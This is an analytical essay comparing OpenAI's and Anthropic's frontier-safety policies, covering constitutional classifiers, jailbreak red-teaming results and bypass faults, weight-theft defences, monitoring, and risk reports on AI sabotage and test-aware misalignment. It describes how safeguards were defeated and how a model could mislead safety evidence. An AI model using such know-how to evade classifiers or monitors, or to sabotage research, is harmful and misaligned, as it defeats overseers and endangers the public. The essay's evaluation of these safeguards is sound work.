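The argument is strong for amateurs and for jailbreaks that spread online. It is weaker for a skilled attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, because no one will report it for the bounty and it may also fool the monitors meant to detect it. AI Lab Watch likewise says the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case is that users will not be able to jailbreak the system persistently. It still rates the overall quality of OpenAI's work as similar to that of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and better than that of every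 other AI company.

OpenAI's system card makes a much shorter case for security, in one two-paragraph section on protecting the weights that closely follows the wording of the June announcement. The section mentions access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and internal security teams. It does not go through the practices that Appendix C requires or report an audit. AI Lab Watch thinks OpenAI probably believed it met its High standard, but notes that the company never clearly said so and that an outsider could not disprove such a claim.

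The finding covered ChatGPT agent with these safeguards, but OpenAI could reuse much of the work. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI treated that release's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology in the same way. The framework allows for such reuse because OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built and tested.

### When a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards

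OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent relied on its own safeguards, but the framework also lets the company lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

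Mowshowitz finds the basic idea reasonable and particularly likes the public acknowledgement, which would draw attention to the other company's behaviour. He would have OpenAI name that company. He also wants a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and that its protections include everything the rival has and more. Without that check, two companies could each call the other reckless, and both could lower their safeguards. He warns, too, that the clause would make an easy excuse when the competitor's model is well behind.

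Competitors' models can also affect the outcome less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from those models every time it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions apply when OpenAI changes the level of safeguards it requires, but they do not clearly apply when the group gives more weight to a rival's model in an ordinary review. A careless release by another company could therefore make a finding of "sufficiently minimized" easier to reach without any public announcement.

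### How much the framework guarantees

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework obliges OpenAI to do. Using a method from the study of how objects shape people's behaviour, they sorted its provisions by strength, from those that allow an action to those that demand it. They found many provisions that request an action and none that demand one. For example, OpenAI asks its staff to evaluate certain risks, but its leadership can skip the evaluation. The leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can reject the group's advice.

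Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They fault OpenAI for prioritizing only 3 of 24 categories of AI risk, but the other 21 include risks such as environmental damage and unfair discrimination, which this framework was never meant to cover. They also argue that by dropping the Medium rating, OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities, but the 2023 scorecard already allowed those releases. They define a demand as something nobody can work around. Hardly any voluntary company policy could pass that test, so failing it does not show that OpenAI's framework is worse than its competitors'. They studied no other company's framework, which they list as a limitation.

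Their point about the leadership's power is strong, and Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion when the framework came out. He calls it a "trust us" document because the leadership can make whatever decision it wants and rewrite the rules. He would prefer that the team that runs the tests, the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board each have a veto. He also thinks that nobody knows how to make the safeguards robust, and that over a long period they would mostly delay problems, especially if a model was well above the High threshold.

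The best reply to Mowshowitz's criticism is in the framework's text, which says that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release and that OpenAI will halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. The leadership decides whether OpenAI has met these requirements, but it can't openly ignore them without breaking the company's published policy. OpenAI also promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, let employees request a summary of the group's recommendation, and publish the company's reasoning for major releases. If the leadership overruled the group, the board could reverse the decision. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for being clear about how little it commits to.

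The ChatGPT agent release supports this reply to some extent. OpenAI had no proof that the model had reached High and could have used that to avoid the extra work, but it applied the stricter rules anyway and let outsiders attack the safeguards. However, the safeguards were ready and the group recommended release, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between following the framework and launching the product.

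California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives the firmer promises some legal force. The law probably adds little to the central finding, because a company's leaders can accept a large residual risk and still follow the framework as written. They also make the final decision on changes to it. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but the rewrite was still under way when Astra neared that threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

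## Anthropic's two ASL-3 standards and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Like OpenAI, Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, and it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. But Anthropic's policy has separate standards for deployment and security, and the company had to argue that it met both.

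### What each standard demands

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for all the company's models. It includes training a model to refuse harmful requests, and security that can probably stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is stricter and consists of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. Anthropic had not yet worked out the details of ASL-4.

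Capability thresholds determine which standards a model needs. The threshold that mattered for Claude Opus 4 is CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could do with the model against what they could have done with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year. A model at CBRN-3 needs both standards, while a model that can fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic needs the Security Standard and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misalignment.

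| Standard | Criterion | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the deployed model |
| Deployment | Defence in depth | Build several layers, so that one can catch what another misses |
| Deployment | Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get help that makes them much more dangerous than other available tools would |
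| Deployment | Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully help an attacker |
| Deployment | Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and review it regularly |
| Deployment | Trusted users | Set rules for giving vetted users a less guarded model, and show that other controls protect equally well |
| Deployment | Third-party environments | Document how the model meets these criteria on partners' systems |
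| Security | Threat modelling | Work out who might try to steal the weights and how |
| Security | Security frameworks | Follow industry standards for access, software supply chains and monitoring, with roughly 5–10% of staff in security work |
| Security | Audits | Plan independent reviews and attacks by expert testers, and report the findings to management |
| Security | Third-party environments | Document how partners' systems meet these criteria |

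The red-teaming criterion applies to any system that the general public can use. Anthropic sets no minimum number of red-teaming hours and no pass mark, but notes that a model might never pass if the company released its weights or let untrusted customers fine-tune it without checks.

Anthropic names the attackers its security has to stop. This is clearer than OpenAI's list of required practices, which doesn't name any. Anthropic's list includes activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that attack many targets with known techniques. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic argues that these excluded attackers would gain little from a model at this level, which further testing should confirm. But this reasoning depends on a state keeping stolen weights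 to itself, when it could also pass them on or lose them to someone else.

The consequences of failing also differ. If Anthropic can't meet the Deployment Standard, even with temporary measures, it has to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, but it can keep training. If it can't meet the Security Standard, it has to delete the weights and stop training any model at least as capable until its security is good enough.

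The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has met the standards. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Like OpenAI, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation.

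### Why Anthropic did not wait for proof

Under the policy, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 protections not to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on several tests related to weapons, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved more modestly, and Anthropic judged that it was not close to the threshold.

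Anthropic had decided to use the stronger safeguards before it had these results. It wanted to have them ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. It kept testing Claude Opus 4 after the launch and said it might return the model to ASL-2.

Anthropic's policy required it to apply ASL-3 or an equivalent once it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, although the company wrote in its announcement that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Anthropic did choose to build the safeguards early, which probably saved it from having to delay the launch or rely on temporary measures. Outsiders could learn little from the decision to apply ASL-3 about how dangerous the model was.

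### How Anthropic read its own deployment standard

The Deployment Standard calls for safeguards that are robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company can't quantify this requirement because there are no solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. Anthropic therefore set out to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in their way.

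Anthropic admits that the standard could be read more strictly, such as requiring protection against every path to harm or safeguards that never fail. It rejects these readings because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. That is reasonable, but a standard can require more than a significant obstacle without requiring a perfect one. The red-teaming criterion, under which attackers must be "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently, seems to do so. Anthropic interpreted the standard for a model it wanted to release, as OpenAI did with the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

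Anthropic consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and other experts about how an attack might work. It concluded, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, that a novice would need help over weeks or months. The novice would have to ask dozens of questions, and so would need a universal jailbreak. The new safeguards therefore don't aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of sarin. They also don't address misuse unrelated to these weapons. Anthropic recognizes that a novice might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out without further help, and it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

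At launch, the new classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For those three, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on the ASL-2 safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests.

### How the classifiers work

The main new safeguard is a pair of classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals but blocks content about purifying restricted chemicals. A model that does not refuse requests then writes thousands of example requests and answers for these categories. Software translates and rephrases the examples and adds known jailbreaks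 to them.

Anthropic uses the examples to train two language models. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops mid-sentence. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the constitution and train new classifiers.

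### What the tests showed

Anthropic tested several versions, and only some of the results concern the classifiers it planned to use with Claude Opus 4.

| Test | Classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invited red teamers, about 4,700 hours, ten questions | Early prototype | No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Automated attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions | Improved version | Under 5% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
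| Public challenge, eight chemical-weapons questions | Earlier version | Of 339 people who got past the first question, four answered all eight |
| 10,000 automated attacks on 25 biology questions | Version close to release | Blocked 99.7% |
| Replay of successful attacks on the early prototype | Version close to release | Blocked 98.3%; the prototype blocked 93.1% |

For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Another model compared each answer with the unguarded model's answer. When an answer had to match all of the unguarded model's detail instead of half, no report contained passing answers to more than five of the ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

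One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifier, which had worked. An attacker could still exploit such a fault, though, and the UK AI Security Institute later found similar gaps around OpenAI's monitors.

The improved version had much smaller drawbacks. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These classifiers blocked only chemical weapons content. When the team used the same method with the wider constitution from the first test, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. These wrong refusals may be one reason Anthropic started with biology alone.

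The public challenge is better evidence than the automated attacks, because people can adapt. Anthropic estimates that the four who succeeded each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. A grader also told participants when an answer was good enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. But 50 hours is little more than a week of full-time work, and Anthropic's threat model assumes an attacker has months. The production classifiers are also smaller and tuned to cause fewer false alarms, so Anthropic warns that they may be easier to beat.

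Part of Anthropic's case is that a jailbroken model gives worse answers. Anthropic reports that the unguarded model's answers in the challenge scored "consistently much higher" than jailbroken ones. Its figures show this for seven of the eight questions, but on the eighth, jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and unguarded ones 4.4. Participants also had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the jailbroken scores probably understate how good a jailbroken model's answers could be.

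Anthropic tested this more directly in a separate trial, which gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a skilled red teamer's jailbreak. The people using the model without safeguards wrote significantly better plans. Those using the jailbroken model did about as well as those with only the internet, even though they got an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would make a model this much less useful.

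Later work supports that warning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science test under two kinds of jailbreak. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Because the drop varies this much, they think attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce the model's ability less.

Red teamers also found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the two-classifier design in 695,000 attempts. Four of these let them get answers to all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and took an average of 27 hours to find. One cause was that the output classifier checked answers without access to the requests, so a disguised answer could look harmless.

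Anthropic's newer system judges the answer together with the request. A check on the main model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. In a month of trials on real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It adds 3.5% as much compute as the older classifiers did. Red teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak.

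This is encouraging, but at the old rate they would have found only about four vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so some of the improvement could be luck. A bounty can also miss universal jailbreaks. No participant found one for an intermediate version, but experts outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### When a jailbreak gets through

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed and prepared for them. Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for harmful exchanges that the live classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for them.

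Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can train a new classifier on many variations of it written by a language model. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the first red-teaming program. After training on variations of the earlier half, the success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took less than an hour and testing it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so each quick fix may make the product slightly worse for biologists. A jailbreak that exposes a deeper flaw could take weeks or months to fix.

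Anthropic predicts that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is the closest it comes to putting a number on the residual risk. A limit of 36 to 73 days a year seems high for a safeguard against catastrophe. Anthropic argues that an attacker needs help for weeks or months, so a jailbreak that soon stops working is of limited use. But an attacker can save questions for the days when a jailbreak works. The prediction is not very reassuring if a single good session is enough to make a plan, which Anthropic can't exclude.

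### Keeping the weights in

To meet the Security Standard, Anthropic added more than 100 new controls, and it describes several of them.

The most unusual security measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that copying them out under such a limit is slow. Anthropic doesn't publish its limits, but at one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy. The company could notice and block the traffic in that time. The limits were still preliminary at launch, but Anthropic expected them to eventually become tight enough to make theft very difficult even for someone who had already broken into its systems.

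Two-person authorization, which Anthropic had planned in 2024, makes it harder to misuse one employee's account. Anyone asking for access to the weights also has to use a physical security key and give a reason. Staff computers run only software on an approved list, which blocks simpler malware. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that its security depends on.

Anthropic gives much less evidence for its security than for its classifiers. It says outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements, and professional testers attack its systems. It doesn't say whether any of those testers came close to accessing the model weights. Security staff made up 5.2% of its employees, just inside the expected range. Anthropic also lists "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the things it still wanted to reduce, so some controls did not yet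 apply everywhere. There are good reasons to keep security details secret, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own statement that it met the standard.

### Which insiders the standard covers

Anthropic changed the Security Standard in the same month that it declared the standard met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, promised controls against "most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 promises controls against "basic" insider risk and excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

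The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has no access. So the standard no longer covers the employees who could most easily take the weights, even if they act alone and have no special skill.

In its public change log, Anthropic calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote. The timing alone makes that description hard to accept. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before declaring that it had met it, which gives outsiders reason to ask whether it would have met the earlier version. Anthropic doesn't answer that question in the activation report.

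Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's change log. It argues that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. It adds that only a few employees could steal the weights, so these employees don't change the risk much.

This argument works for an employee who wants to build a weapon, since the chance that one of a few trusted people wants to do so is tiny. It is weaker for an employee who sells or publishes the weights, because one theft could then give thousands of people an unguarded model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic says a thief is unlikely to make the model widely available, because theft would be very hard for the vast majority of attackers and the thief would have to share the model without the company noticing and stopping the distribution.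 But employees with access belong to the small minority for whom theft is easier, and shutting down a website doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Anthropic says the main danger from models that can automate AI research is sabotage by the AI inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft. If so, a standard for protecting weights from theft does little against that danger, and Anthropic has to rely mostly on the written case about misalignment.

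The change probably made less difference in practice than on paper. An employee who wants the weights still needs a colleague's approval and has to get a huge file past the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic also promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. But it dropped the claim that this protection was already good enough, so its finding on security doesn't cover those insiders.

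### Partners, vetted customers and continued monitoring

Anthropic's finding also covers copies of the model that run on other companies' systems. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security controls, including code review by several people, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, and regular test attacks. It says the classifiers work consistently on all platforms, while offline monitoring and the response to jailbreaks differ in some technical details. The documentation of how partners' systems meet the Deployment Standard is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the model is as well protected on a cloud partner's platform as on Anthropic's own. This matters because an attacker would look for the platform with the weakest protection.

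Some customers, such as biologists, need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic can exempt an organization from some of the blocking after checking by hand that it is legitimate, protects its systems and has followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor these customers and can switch the classifiers back on. Its finding also assumes that they guard their accounts well, because someone who steals an exempt customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software to Anthropic, gets a less guarded model without a jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and considers this route unlikely. Anthropic's policy requires the replacement controls to protect as well as the classifiers do, but the company publishes no test of them like those it ran on the classifiers.

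The finding depends on the safeguards continuing to run. Anthropic says that if the output classifier fails and the model keeps answering harmful questions, the effect is worse than that of a public jailbreak. It promises to watch for changes such as new jailbreaks, leaked keys, a rising black-market price for jailbreaks, and differences between products. If one of these could seriously weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer has 30 days to investigate and act, which is a long time compared with the weeks or months taken by the attack Anthropic worries about. The company also lists possible responses, such as stronger classifiers or larger bounties, but calls them examples and not commitments.

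The policy also required Anthropic to reconsider the safeguards before it launched a substantially different model, put an existing one into a new kind of product, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Otherwise, Anthropic had to approve them again at least once a year. It replaced the policy with a very different one in February 2026, before the first yearly deadline.

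## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and one model sold with two sets of safeguards

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had activated ASL-3. In the old version, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that states how much risk remains and why it is going ahead. The August 2026 report frankly describes safeguards that failed, but the new policy requires Anthropic to do less about such failures than the old one did.

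### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision since February, took effect on 8 July. The company argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It therefore separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do, and says it can't commit to the latter unilaterally.

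| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that neither the product nor stolen weights make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires much stronger security |
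| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that leads to catastrophe |
| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical AI development work, test alignment, and pursue ambitious security research | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own leaders and the models themselves |

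Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for safeguards it already has, but it no longer plans to define ASL-4 and higher levels in advance, because it found lists of controls too rigid. Its 2025 protections are now a minimum, so its classifiers, for example, must be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. But this minimum could become inadequate as attackers improve, and Anthropic does not guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendation for CB-1.

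The promise to delay is now much narrower and covers only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. These promises don't cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but can't automate AI research. They also don't apply if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic seems most worried about. The company says it may pause in other circumstances too.

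Anthropic publishes its longer-term plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public targets and not hard commitments. One goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished this system in October, almost three months early. In April, Anthropic marked an easier goal as achieved because it had launched some ambitious research projects, and then replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

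The policy is stricter than OpenAI's framework about using comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead. If Anthropic judges that the industry's models pose a high risk, but wants to proceed partly because its own model adds little to it, it must explain the comparison in the Risk Report and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can take rival models into account in an ordinary review without any such step.

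### From evidence to "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment is mainly about sabotage. For example, a model that does much of Anthropic's research might interfere with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety.

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that is both "pervasive" (present in most situations) and unknown to staff. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to rule out, so Anthropic argues instead that the expected harm from it is low.

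Anthropic then considers its safeguards, which include automated monitoring of internal use, reviews of code changes, isolated test environments and classifiers that block actions. It thinks these are likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or limited to certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is unknown and pervasive. The rating therefore depends mostly on there being no model with unknown, pervasive misalignment. In the ASL-3 case for biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic accepted that the model might be dangerous and relied on its safeguards.

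Anthropic's evidence that no such model exists comes from its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It judges that each of these four kinds of evidence makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them into "very unlikely". This is sound if the four are independent. For example, if each had a one in five chance of missing the problem, all four would miss it about once in 600 cases. But a model that can tell when it is being tested could make several kinds of evidence misleading at once, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

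Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It raised the rating anyway because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. This was prudent, because such surprises suggest the arguments may have missed something. However, it means nobody can work out the rating from the arguments alone. Anthropic has described Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but its policy doesn't define "low" or "very low".

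Anthropic's ratings of individual models changed in the same way. It rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5, released in July, as "very low" and that of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as "low". The August report came out between the two releases, so the higher rating may reflect greater caution by the company rather than worse behaviour by the newer model.

Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. The model took 24 minutes to produce a review, which described the misalignment section as largely faithful but one part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to the review, a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was especially informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published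 the report without expanding on the first two. A model's review of the case for its own safety is weak evidence that the case is right, but its criticisms are more useful because outside reviewers with access to the records can check them.

### The weapons ratings

In its February report, Anthropic used a similar structure for chemical and biological weapons. It described the threat and the model's abilities, then the safeguards, and then gave an overall risk level. In August it rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to a news report on the investment platform Webull.

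The August rating for known weapons follows a serious failure. The Next Web reports that the biological classifiers had never run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the relatively unskilled attackers in the CB-1 threat model.

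Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations afterwards, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This suggests that little such misuse occurred, provided that Sonnet 5 caught most of the harmful conversations.

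It is less reassuring about the ratings. Anthropic declared in May 2025 that it met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and in February 2026 it rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms. It has now changed the February rating to "low". Detection rates could not have revealed this gap, just as they could not have revealed the gaps that government testers found in OpenAI's products. Anthropic concludes that other such gaps are more likely than it had thought.

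For novel weapons, the rating depends on where Anthropic puts the threshold. Until May 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Now it has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In August, Anthropic found that its models don't meet the new definition. They might well have met the old one, since Anthropic acknowledged that they may give such attackers significant help.

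Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. It has a good argument, because saving a team some time is less dangerous than replacing an expert the team could never hire. But Anthropic also narrowed its definition of insider threats in the month it declared the ASL-3 Security Standard met, so this is the second time it has changed a criterion it was close to meeting. Crossing CB-2 would bring in the wider protections in Anthropic's plan and invite comparison with its recommendation for security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but it would not force the company to pause.

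### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, of which Fable's are stronger. Capability thresholds apply to a model without its safeguards, so any finding on CB-1 or CB-2 must be the same for both. The security controls must also be equally strong, because stealing either version's weights would give a thief the same model. Only the risk from use through Anthropic's service can differ.

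The policy allows for two versions of a model because the ASL-3 protections include exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. Anthropic's case for the version with full safeguards depends on how well the classifiers and monitoring withstand determined attackers. The case for a less guarded version depends on whom the company approves, what they do with the model, and whether anyone else can gain access. This is harder to test, because a company can pay people to look for jailbreaks but can't easily measure how many of its approved customers are dishonest or careless with their accounts.

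An incident with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is the best available evidence of how this could go wrong. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to obtain an API key and reached models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic learned of the access only after an outside tip, and cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any weights or customer data, but an attacker trying to build a biological weapon would have had two weeks with one of Anthropic's most capable models.

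In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes notable misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case someone used a model's answers without permission to train another model. This is a good sign but weak evidence, since the report can only include misuse that Anthropic detected. Fable 5 had also been available only since June, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that relatively few customers had adopted it.

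### Outside reviewers and the research threshold

Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report. METR has reviewed parts of both reports anyway. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk.

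METR's reviews of the August report were more favourable about the risk itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarises METR as doubting the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low.

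METR disagreed with Anthropic more sharply about the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles to two years' worth in one year and automation is plausibly the cause. If more computing power and better algorithms together usually produce a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if overall progress stays steady, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

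In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that this model probably did not meet the threshold.

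Both statements can be true, but together they leave it unclear which rules apply. The requirement for an outside review depends on whether a particular model is highly capable. One of the promises to delay also applies if Anthropic will "imminently" develop such a model, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. That evidence would be hard to get. A company could therefore announce that it had met its most serious threshold without having to stop anything.

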